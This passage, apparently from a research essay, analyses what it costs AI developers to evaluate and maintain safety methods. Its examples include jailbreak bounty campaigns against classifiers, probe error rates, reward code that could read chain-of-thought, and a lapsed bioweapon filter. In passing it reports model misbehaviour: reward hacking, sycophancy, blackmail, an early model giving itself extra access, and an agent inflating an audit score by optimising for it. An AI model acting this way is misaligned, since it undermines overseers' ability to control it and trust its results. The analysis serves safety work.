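Production models already have other safeguards, so a new method's value depends on how much it adds to them. Suppose the existing safeguards stop 95% of attacks and the new method, tested alone, stops 90%. If the two fail independently, the share of attacks that get through falls from 5% to 0.5%. If the new method stops only attacks that the existing safeguards already stop, the share stays at 5%. Testing the method alone can't distinguish between these cases, and users may get extra false alarms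 in both.

The model also changes before release, and results from one model are only indirect evidence about the next. Cunningham and colleagues' four systems guarded three models, and the team did its main probe experiments on a fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.

### What two adopters did

Anthropic offered outside red-teamers bounties of up to $35,000 to find a single technique that would get past its classifiers and make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and drew out at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, most of a working year for one person, and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

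Even this much testing leaves room for doubt. Red-teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the 2025 design in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and every attempt had the same chance of success, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would turn up in the newer system. Anthropic also changed four of the questions and the bounty rules between the two campaigns, which makes them harder to compare. Bounty hunters can also miss vulnerabilities. Experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that worked on every question against the earlier cascade of two classifiers, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

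Red-teaming reveals little about ordinary users, who send nearly all the traffic. Anthropic used its month-long shadow deployment to find out how often the new system would refuse their requests. The system scored real queries but couldn't block any, so a badly tuned classifier wouldn't have harmed users.

A shadow deployment doesn't measure the rate of false alarms or the number of attacks the system missed. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, but some of those may have been real attacks, so somebody has to read them to find the rate of false alarms. Counting the missed attacks is much harder. If one exchange in 100,000 were an attack, reviewers would have to read about 10 million exchanges to find 100 attacks, so developers need red-teamers as well.

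Engineers also have to do much of the integration before a shadow deployment can start. The probe reads Claude's activations while Claude is answering customers, so Anthropic had to connect it to the serving system to learn whether it was good enough to keep. Training methods have no exact equivalent of a shadow deployment, because a retrained model writes different answers and what users type next depends on the answers they get. At some point the developer has to try the new model on real users.

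For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tracked nine error rates, four for false alarms and five for missed attacks. They kept four of the nine types of data out of training to test the probes on unfamiliar inputs. The table compares the probe they selected with one designed by AlphaEvolve.

| Test data | Type used in training? | Selected probe's errors | AlphaEvolve probe's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | 0.7% | 0.1% |
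| Harmless: short security questions | Yes | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Harmless: security conversations | Yes | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | No | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Attacks: short prompts | Yes | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Attacks: conversations | Yes | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Attacks: very long prompts | No | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Attacks: rewritten as stories | No | 42.5% | 27.6% |

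Neither probe is better on all nine rates. On 100 million ordinary prompts a day, the selected probe would flag 700,000 and the other would flag 100,000. But the selected probe catches far more of the known jailbreaks. A product team that weighted the rates differently could reasonably have chosen the other probe.

Building the test sets took substantial work. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The team excluded 1,711 of 2,147 very long attack prompts because the requests hidden in them also appeared in the training data. With the remaining 436 prompts, a measured miss rate of 3% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points.

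### How many examples a developer needs

Standard statistics give the number of examples needed for a given precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers report a standard error with each score, from which readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval. For a rate p, rearranging the formula for that interval gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / E²,

where n is the number of independent examples and E is the margin of error on either side. To measure a flag rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, a developer needs

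n = 3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001² ≈ 192,000

exchanges, of which about 96 would be flagged. A service that answers 100 million queries a day collects that many in under three minutes. A university group might never have access to so much real traffic. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used for its 2025 estimate, it would expect two or three flags.

Capability differences are harder to measure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safety method has lowered a model's score on a test, and the models with and without the method, A and B, each get about half the questions right. If each model answers its own set of questions, the number needed per model is

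n = 1.96² [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / E².

For a margin of 0.5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.5 / 0.005², or about 77,000 independent questions per model.

Paired comparison lowers this number. Both models answer the same questions, and the developer analyses the difference on each one. The variance of that difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so it shrinks if the models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), half the unpaired figure. That halves the requirement to about 38,000 questions.

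Asking each question several times and averaging the answers further reduces the number of questions needed. On MATH500, a mathematics test, Wang found that the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from randomness in the models' answers. If it is exactly half, about 11,000 questions are enough with ten answers per question. But each model then has to produce about 108,000 answers instead of 38,000, which takes more compute.

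These numbers are still optimistic. A developer that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point loss needs about 78,000 paired questions by Miller's formula, roughly twice as many as for a half-point margin. Questions may also not be independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the same precision takes about nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. Making up for that with more questions alone would take about three to six times as many.

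Few tests come close to this size. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, has 500 questions, and Wang notes that leading tests of agents often have fewer than 1,000. With 500 paired questions and scores near 50%, the margin is about 4.4 points. A method could show "no measurable loss" on such a test and still cause a loss that customers would notice. To show that a method does no harm, a developer has to decide in advance how large a loss it would accept and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses limits of this kind. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model to check that its procedure doesn't show a difference where none exists.

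Because E is squared in the formula, a small performance tax is much harder to measure than a large one. Measuring a difference to within five points takes about 400 paired questions, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 40,000. Even when a method's inventor correctly believes that it barely reduces performance, the developer may have to do a lot of work to confirm this, and that work is itself an integration cost.

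### Many changes in one training run

A developer can't determine whether a difference comes from the method or from luck in training just by testing on more questions. Two training runs with the same recipe produce slightly different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random. Wang compared models that differed only in this randomness. Significant differences between their scores appeared more often than the usual statistics predict on one question-answering test and less often on another, so a developer can't assume the effect is negligible.

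A small probe is easy to retrain. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of one design. A typical version had a weighted error of 7.6%, and the one they selected had 4.5%. They also compared the selected probe with the AlphaEvolve probe over many simulated repeats of the whole procedure, and each won about half the time. If they had trained each design only once, they could easily have mistaken a lucky run for a better design.

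Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the training runs for Geodesic's alignment pretraining, because each model took about 20,000 chip-hours. The error bars on their misalignment scores therefore cover different wordings of the prompts but not different training runs. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable from one run to another, and the largest drops in misalignment are probably too big to be due to chance. The loss of two to four points in average capability is much less certain.

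Suppose that luck alone shifts a model's average score by a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single runs then has a margin of

1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points,

so a four-point loss would stand out but a two-point loss wouldn't. To bring the margin down to one point, the researchers would need eight runs of each version, or about 320,000 chip-hours in total. Geodesic's late version, which adds documents to a finished base model, needs about 36 chip-hours a run before post-training, so 16 runs would take fewer than 600. They would cover luck only in the last stage, because every run would start from the same base model. Still, this is another reason for a developer to prefer methods it can add late.

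A developer's own training run usually includes many changes at once. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with users. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers useful in many cases.

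Small harms can build up this way without any single test detecting them. If five changes each make a model flatter users in an extra 0.4% of its answers, each could pass a test that is accurate to half a percentage point, but together they would add two percentage points. Finding the cause afterwards is also difficult. Engineers would have to compare eight versions of the model just to test every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named.

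If an alignment method goes into a training run with a dozen other changes and the finished model scores badly, the team may not be able to show that the method wasn't the cause. The method is then easy to drop if it earns the company nothing. Even if the model behaves well, the team can't be sure that the method helped. For example, Anthropic could only tentatively credit Claude Opus 5's better behaviour to updated training environments.

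### Whether release testing already covers the work

One objection is that developers evaluate every release anyway, so testing an extra method adds little work. OpenAI says in a post that it runs safety checks before a launch and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model so the company can compare their ratings and usage. A longer extract quoted by the blogger Willison (2025) says the company also runs formal evaluations and has experts spend a lot of time with each new model. If all this happens regardless, a team could add a safety dataset and look for changes in the usual scores.

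For some methods, that is nearly right. The usual tests would quickly reveal a loss as large as the one DirectRefusal caused, and could also show that RLHF had made a model more useful. Test sets can also be reused. Once Google DeepMind had the data to measure its nine error rates, it could use the same data to compare many probe designs.

But release tests check whether the whole model is good enough to launch, and they don't isolate the effect of one method. They can also miss important effects, as when OpenAI's checks failed to keep the sycophantic update from its users. And they may not cover the harm that a new method is meant to prevent. Reflection commissioned 1,500 hours of red-teaming from two firms for all of Beam, while Anthropic's red-teamers spent more than that on one safeguard. Reflection also ran more than 33,000 extra test episodes just for its short policy against prompt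 injection.

A large company can easily afford most of this. At $200 an hour, which is only a guess, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming would cost about $350,000. If the new classifiers add 1% to Anthropic's serving bill of about $4.8 billion a year, running them in shadow on all traffic for a month would cost about $4 million. Anthropic ran them only on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its cost would have been lower. Both figures are small compared with the rough estimate of $29 million for building the system.

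The objection is therefore strongest for monitors at large companies, which can test them on live traffic without delaying a release. It is weakest for training methods with small effects, because a developer would have to repeat expensive runs that it would otherwise do once to measure those effects properly. It has little reason to do so for a method that earns it nothing.

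## The cost of keeping a method working

A method that passes every test before release can stop working later, because engineers keep changing the model and the software around it. If nobody notices, outsiders will keep counting the method as adopted even though it no longer does its job. Adopting a method therefore commits someone to checking it for as long as it is in use.

### Technical debt in machine learning

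Software engineers call this kind of cost technical debt, a metaphor the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut saves time now but has to do extra work later, much as a borrower pays interest. In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and eight colleagues at Google, applied the idea to machine learning. They had found that machine-learning systems were fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain.

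Keeping a method working takes effort partly because the parts of a trained system affect each other in undocumented ways. An engineer can often change one component of ordinary software and leave the rest alone, but changing one input to a trained model can alter how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and also apply it to training settings and the choice of data.

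Alignment methods have this problem too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that an imbalance between datasets meant to make Claude safer as an agent made it refuse legitimate requests for help with AI safety research if the prompts had certain stylistic features. Anthropic also tested the monitor that looks for reward hacking during training. The monitor missed one hack because an inoculation prompt had described that behaviour as permitted, although neither method was faulty on its own.

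Hidden dependencies make such effects harder to predict. An "undeclared consumer" is a system that uses another system's output without the owner's knowledge, so the owner can't tell what a change will break. Glue code, which connects separately written packages, adds more dependencies. Sculley and colleagues estimate that glue code might make up at least 95% of a mature machine-learning system. A published alignment method usually arrives as a separate package, so engineers have to write glue code for it and update that code when the software on either side changes.

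A wrong setting can also undermine a method. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August account of a dataset meant to teach Claude to report its own bad behaviour. The idea may have been sound, but a bug gave full weight to everything the assistant did in the examples, so training also taught Claude the bad behaviour. This defeated much of the dataset's purpose, and Anthropic restarted training from a point before it had added the dataset.

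Sculley and colleagues drew on experience and did not measure maintenance costs. A more recent account, Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, suggests that the problems remain for companies running machine-learning systems in production. (Todd Underwood leads reliability at Anthropic.) Engineers can usually release a fix for ordinary software quickly, but building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months. Even a change to the fine-tuning or the standing instructions may take days or weeks to make and test.

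Faults are also harder to detect. An engineer can set an alarm for a server that stops responding, but defining one for answers that have become slightly worse is much harder. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of machine-learning practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in production. The survey wasn't limited to leading AI companies, which probably monitor more. But a failed safeguard can be especially easy to miss, because the model keeps answering as usual.

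### A rule that needs almost no compute

Even a very simple method can be hard to maintain, as one of Anthropic's safety practices shows. Anthropic's rule is that the reward function, which scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, should not have access to the chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward or punish what the model writes there. This keeps the reasoning more useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic (2025) confirmed in a December update to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it still followed this practice.

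The rule needs almost no compute. Engineers only have to give the reward function the model's answer and actions without the reasoning. They don't need to run an extra model or collect a dataset.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In technical-debt terms, the reward code had become an undeclared consumer of the chain of thought, meaning a component that uses another's output without this being declared. The error occurred in environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

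Before training, Anthropic already screened environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward, and it fixed numerous problems this way. During training, a monitor checked for bad behaviour. In a test, the monitor's main component flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count as severe problems. But as Anthropic describes them, these checks were designed to find tasks that invited cheating and models that cheated, not to find out which parts of an episode the reward code could read.

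Anthropic did not think the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview posed significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but it conceded that they showed a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models".

This kind of error happened more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to a separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. According to the August report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic had more than once believed it had removed almost every source of exposure and then found others. That report lowered the estimate for Mythos Preview to 5.1% but also listed exposure in several other models, including 2.7% of episodes for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

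### What an audit would have caught

Redwood Research guessed that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. It warned that it was speculating wildly about what had happened inside Anthropic. At $1 million a year for an engineer, two person-weeks would cost about $38,000.

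The quickest check that Redwood proposes is for someone to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples include at least one faulty episode is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 8% of samples, the chance that at least one of 100 samples shows it is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For a fault that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is about 1%. The table applies the formula to each reported rate.

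| Model and estimate | Episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 75.6% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | 1,500 |
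| Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

The August figures weaken part of Redwood's estimate. An audit of 100 samples would almost certainly have found the fault in Mythos Preview, but if only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes were exposed, the same audit of that model would have missed the fault about four times in five. Reviewing 1,500 samples at one minute each would take 25 hours, which is more than a few hours but still very little work for a company of Anthropic's size.

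The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault. Redwood notes that someone would have had to tell the reviewer that reward code must not see the chain of thought, and suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem.

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare faults of this kind, because the fault usually belongs to an environment. If a faulty environment exposes the reasoning in every episode, checking one episode from each environment is enough to find it. A developer with 1,000 environments would need 1,000 checks, even if the faulty one supplied only 0.01% of all episodes. Checking one episode per environment could still miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions.

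Redwood also suggests an automated test. A program changes the chain of thought in a recorded episode, leaves everything else as it was, and recalculates the reward, which should stay the same. If the scorer is a language model whose scores vary from one run to the next, engineers can look for differences larger than that variation. The test needs little compute, because the model doesn't have to attempt the task again.

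These checks only work if engineers keep using them. Before the first training run there may be no representative sample of episodes to inspect, and adding or editing an environment after an audit can reintroduce the fault. A couple of person-weeks might be enough to set up a testing process, but not to keep it up to date. Even the setup may take longer than that, since Anthropic kept finding new sources of exposure after it thought it had removed nearly all of them.

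### A hard rule to keep, or a low priority

One reading of these events is that a simple rule became hard to keep because so many people had to follow it. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Suppose that a company has 300 environments and each has a 1% chance of exposing the reasoning. The chance that at least one does is

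1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Even careful teams would probably break the rule somewhere, so it is better to enforce it in one place. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions to prevent undeclared consumers. A company could similarly have its shared software remove the reasoning before any environment's reward code receives an episode. But someone would need the authority to make every group use that software, including groups whose environments already work differently.

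The other reading is that the rule took little effort to follow but Anthropic did not give it much priority. Redwood Research observes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought, so keeping it monitorable was not a top priority. For this reason, Redwood does not consider the incidents representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

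An audit would have taken little work, which supports the second reading. A company that could assign many engineers to its classifiers could have spared one for a few days to inspect the inputs to its reward functions. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 also gave the company a specific reason to check.

However, low priority can't be the whole explanation, because a safeguard that mattered much more to Anthropic lapsed in a similar way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the affected traffic without going back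 to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later reviewed those transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic had spent enough on running these classifiers to show that it cared about them, yet one setting disabled them for a large group of people for eleven months. During that time, an outsider would have correctly listed Claude's classifiers as in production, with no way of knowing about the gap.

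A filter on training data failed for even longer. Anthropic had meant to keep transcripts from one of its alignment experiments out of Claude's training data. According to the August report, as thezvi quotes it, misconfigured filters let the transcripts through for several generations of models. Some websites had copied the transcripts before Anthropic added the marker text meant to identify them, and teams had misunderstood each other about what the filter should do.

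A defender of the second reading could reply that Anthropic gave priority to building these safeguards but not to checking them afterwards. That is probably right. One possible reason is that a team can announce a new classifier and point to the attacks it stops, but will usually have nothing to announce after spending a month confirming that an old one still works.

Both readings seem partly correct. The number of groups building environments better explains why the chain-of-thought error arose and kept returning in new forms. Low priority better explains why nobody found the largest fault before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, since even a small audit would very likely have caught it. A higher priority would probably not have prevented the smaller faults. Later models still had some exposure after Anthropic knew about the problem, although parts of their training may have happened before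 the repairs.

In the adoption inequality, M (the cost of maintaining a method) was small for this rule compared with the cost of building a classifier. But neglecting that maintenance cost much more. The exposure was one reason Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month in April. Most of the cost of the freeze came from the many other faults it dealt with, but the freeze certainly took far more than a couple of person-weeks.

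### Starting again with each model

Other methods need new work even if nobody makes a mistake. An activation probe is trained to interpret certain patterns in one model's activations, and a new model will represent the same things differently. Sculley and colleagues describe the general problem of one system depending on signals from another system that changes over time. Even improving those signals can harm the dependent system, because that system was tuned to their old flaws.

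They usually keep a frozen copy of the old signals until engineers have tested the new ones. This doesn't help with a probe, which has to monitor the new model. Engineers have to run their labelled examples through that model, retrain the probe, reset its thresholds and repeat the tests. A classifier that reads only text can carry over more easily because it doesn't depend on the model's activations, but it still needs testing, since the new model may phrase its answers differently. Anthropic's classifiers therefore take more work to maintain because they use probes, although the probes greatly reduced the compute needed to run them.

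Replacing one part of a monitor can also make the whole monitor worse. Anthropic's combined score (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. If their errors have standard deviations σ_p and σ_c and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined error is

0.55²σ_p² + 0.45²σ_c² + 2(0.55)(0.45)ρσ_pσ_c.

With independent errors and both standard deviations equal to 1, the variance is 0.505. Suppose engineers install a better classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.9, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the probe's. The variance rises 36%, to 0.689, even though the classifier has improved and the probe hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues warn about this effect in any system that combines several models, so engineers can't safely test the new part alone.

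Engineers also need to know exactly which model they are testing. Murphy and Underwood point out that a provider can change a model's weights, standing instructions or safety controls without changing its name. To identify a version properly, the provider has to record its training data, later training, filters and instructions. Murphy and Underwood say most organisations don't do this carefully enough. Without those records, engineers may not know whether last month's test results still apply.

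This recurring work limits how many methods a company can support. If each method takes m engineer-weeks to renew for a new model, and a new model arrives every L weeks, then a team of S engineers can maintain at most

N = SL/m

methods. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has 15 engineers and that renewing a method takes 20 engineer-weeks. The team can maintain 19 methods if a new model arrives every 26 weeks, but only nine if one arrives every 13 weeks. A company that releases models faster has to hire more people, make renewal easier or drop some methods.

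Twenty weeks is probably far too high an estimate for retraining a simple probe, because engineers can reuse the labelled examples and the training takes little compute. Most of the work is likely to be evaluation. Anthropic would have to decide, for example, whether to repeat its 1,736 hours of red-teaming for every new model.

Methods that use training data also need updating when new problems appear. After Anthropic staff saw early versions of Mythos Preview take risky actions during internal use, such as giving themselves extra access, the company added several training environments that penalise such behaviour. Anthropic builds a small test that recreates each subtle problem and takes the training data from a different source, so that it does not train on the tests it uses to judge a model. It also keeps its main audits and monitors out of the process. Anthropic took several months to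 develop its remedy for Claude's blackmail behaviour.

Anthropic writes that it has deliberately left some known problems alone, such as whistleblowing, in which a model reports suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative, because it has not invested in the analysis that a principled fix would need. This is a rare case of a developer citing the amount of work, rather than lost performance, as its reason for leaving an alignment problem unfixed. But it is only indirect evidence about stalled methods, because the missing work was research into the cause of the behaviour, and there was no finished method to install.

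## Whether AI-written code removes the engineering cost

If developers leave alignment methods unused mainly because their engineers lack time, the obstacle should be shrinking, because AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. These self-reported figures measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic concedes that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects that even this was too high.

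Having AI write code does seem to get some neglected work done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Stalled alignment methods may be similar, since they are useful but tedious to install and nobody's priority. But it is much harder to tell whether a model has become more honest than whether an API error has stopped.

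### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can already do much of the work of turning a published idea into a trained model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with minimal human help. In August, Anthropic published a larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

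For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to a monitoring model for approval. The agent then trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, posted the result to a shared forum and started again.

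A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. On each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

c = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀),

where s₀ is the original model's score, s is the new score and 1 is a perfect score. The overall result was the geometric mean of these values. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would therefore score zero, which discouraged the agents from concentrating on a single test.

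According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to devise methods, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents also had far more attempts, about 150 for each failure. If every method were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, while the best of four (roughly the number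 of human ideas per failure) would be about one above. The results on the unseen benchmark suggest that the improvements were real, but the agents' lead over people is less certain.

The agents mostly used techniques that other people had published, which matters more for stalled methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Five agents worked for 48 hours each, or 240 hours in total, so the 150 methods took at most 1.6 hours each on average. At the paper's estimate of $4 an hour, trying a published method on a small model now costs about $6, not counting the training chips.

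Even if AI writes the code, a team still has to measure how much the method reduces performance. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced capability, but their samples were so small that a method could pass even if its score on the instruction-following test dropped by about 11 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten of the winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. Some of the methods started from the same model, so the results weren't fully independent, but there was probably a real loss. A production team would need much larger tests to measure it.

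### Two trials closer to production

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The copies recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. Anthropic then tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training infrastructure and found no statistically significant improvement. The trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that such methods can't work in production. The engineering was evidently manageable in this case, but the result gave Anthropic no reason to adopt the method.

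The August experiment came closer to success. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one had only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% is probably inflated. It could change only the training data, so anything it found would fit the existing pipeline.

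Chen and colleagues don't report that Anthropic used any of these methods in a released model. They describe the results as early evidence that automated alignment training could become practical soon, and plan more work on production-grade models.

### A search for better probes

Google DeepMind researchers automated a smaller task by using AlphaEvolve to design probes for Gemini. AlphaEvolve starts with a working program, has a language model rewrite it, scores the new versions, and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. In one run, it tried about 2,500 designs.

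Kramár and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's probe closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one. In their main results, the weighted error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a 28% reduction, which is half the gap only if the best possible probe would still have an error of about 1.5%. The biggest improvement was on attacks hidden in very long prompts, where the starting probe missed 88% and AlphaEvolve's missed 5%. But the probe that the researchers designed themselves did about as well overall.

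The search also created work. The researchers had to build an environment to score the designs, run a small search, work out why other measures lagged behind the score, and fix the environment before running a larger search. Some apparent progress came from lucky starting weights. When they used AlphaEvolve to generate jailbreaks, it sometimes found prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring treated a missing answer as a success. Kramár and colleagues say that building a good environment involves a large overhead. Google's engineers still had to connect the probes to Gemini afterward.

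### From written code to released software

Even if agents write all the code for a method, people may have to review it before it goes into a production system. Two large studies suggest that this review limits how much faster companies can work, though both studies cover ordinary software rather than alignment methods.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. Output approached the target after ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had tripled compared with early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

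| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so there was no obvious drop in quality, but He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so other companies may gain less.

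The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

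A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage and Y the finished output, all equal to 1 at the start. If code and human effort count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. With an unlimited supply of code, Y would reach 1.26. Almost all further progress has to come from adding human effort or reducing the amount needed.

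AI systems can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, offers no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. Developers may turn to it because they already have too much to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic. Anthropic itself says only that this will happen if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

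*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also provides some evidence, from AI developers' public code across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Their low rate therefore partly reflects differences between contributors rather than an effect of AI.

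### Which costs should fall

AI agents should reduce compatibility work more than other engineering work, because they are good at tasks such as rewriting a method for a different training system, where a test can show whether the new version gives the same results as the old one. The reduction may be smaller in older systems. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age itself may not explain the difference.

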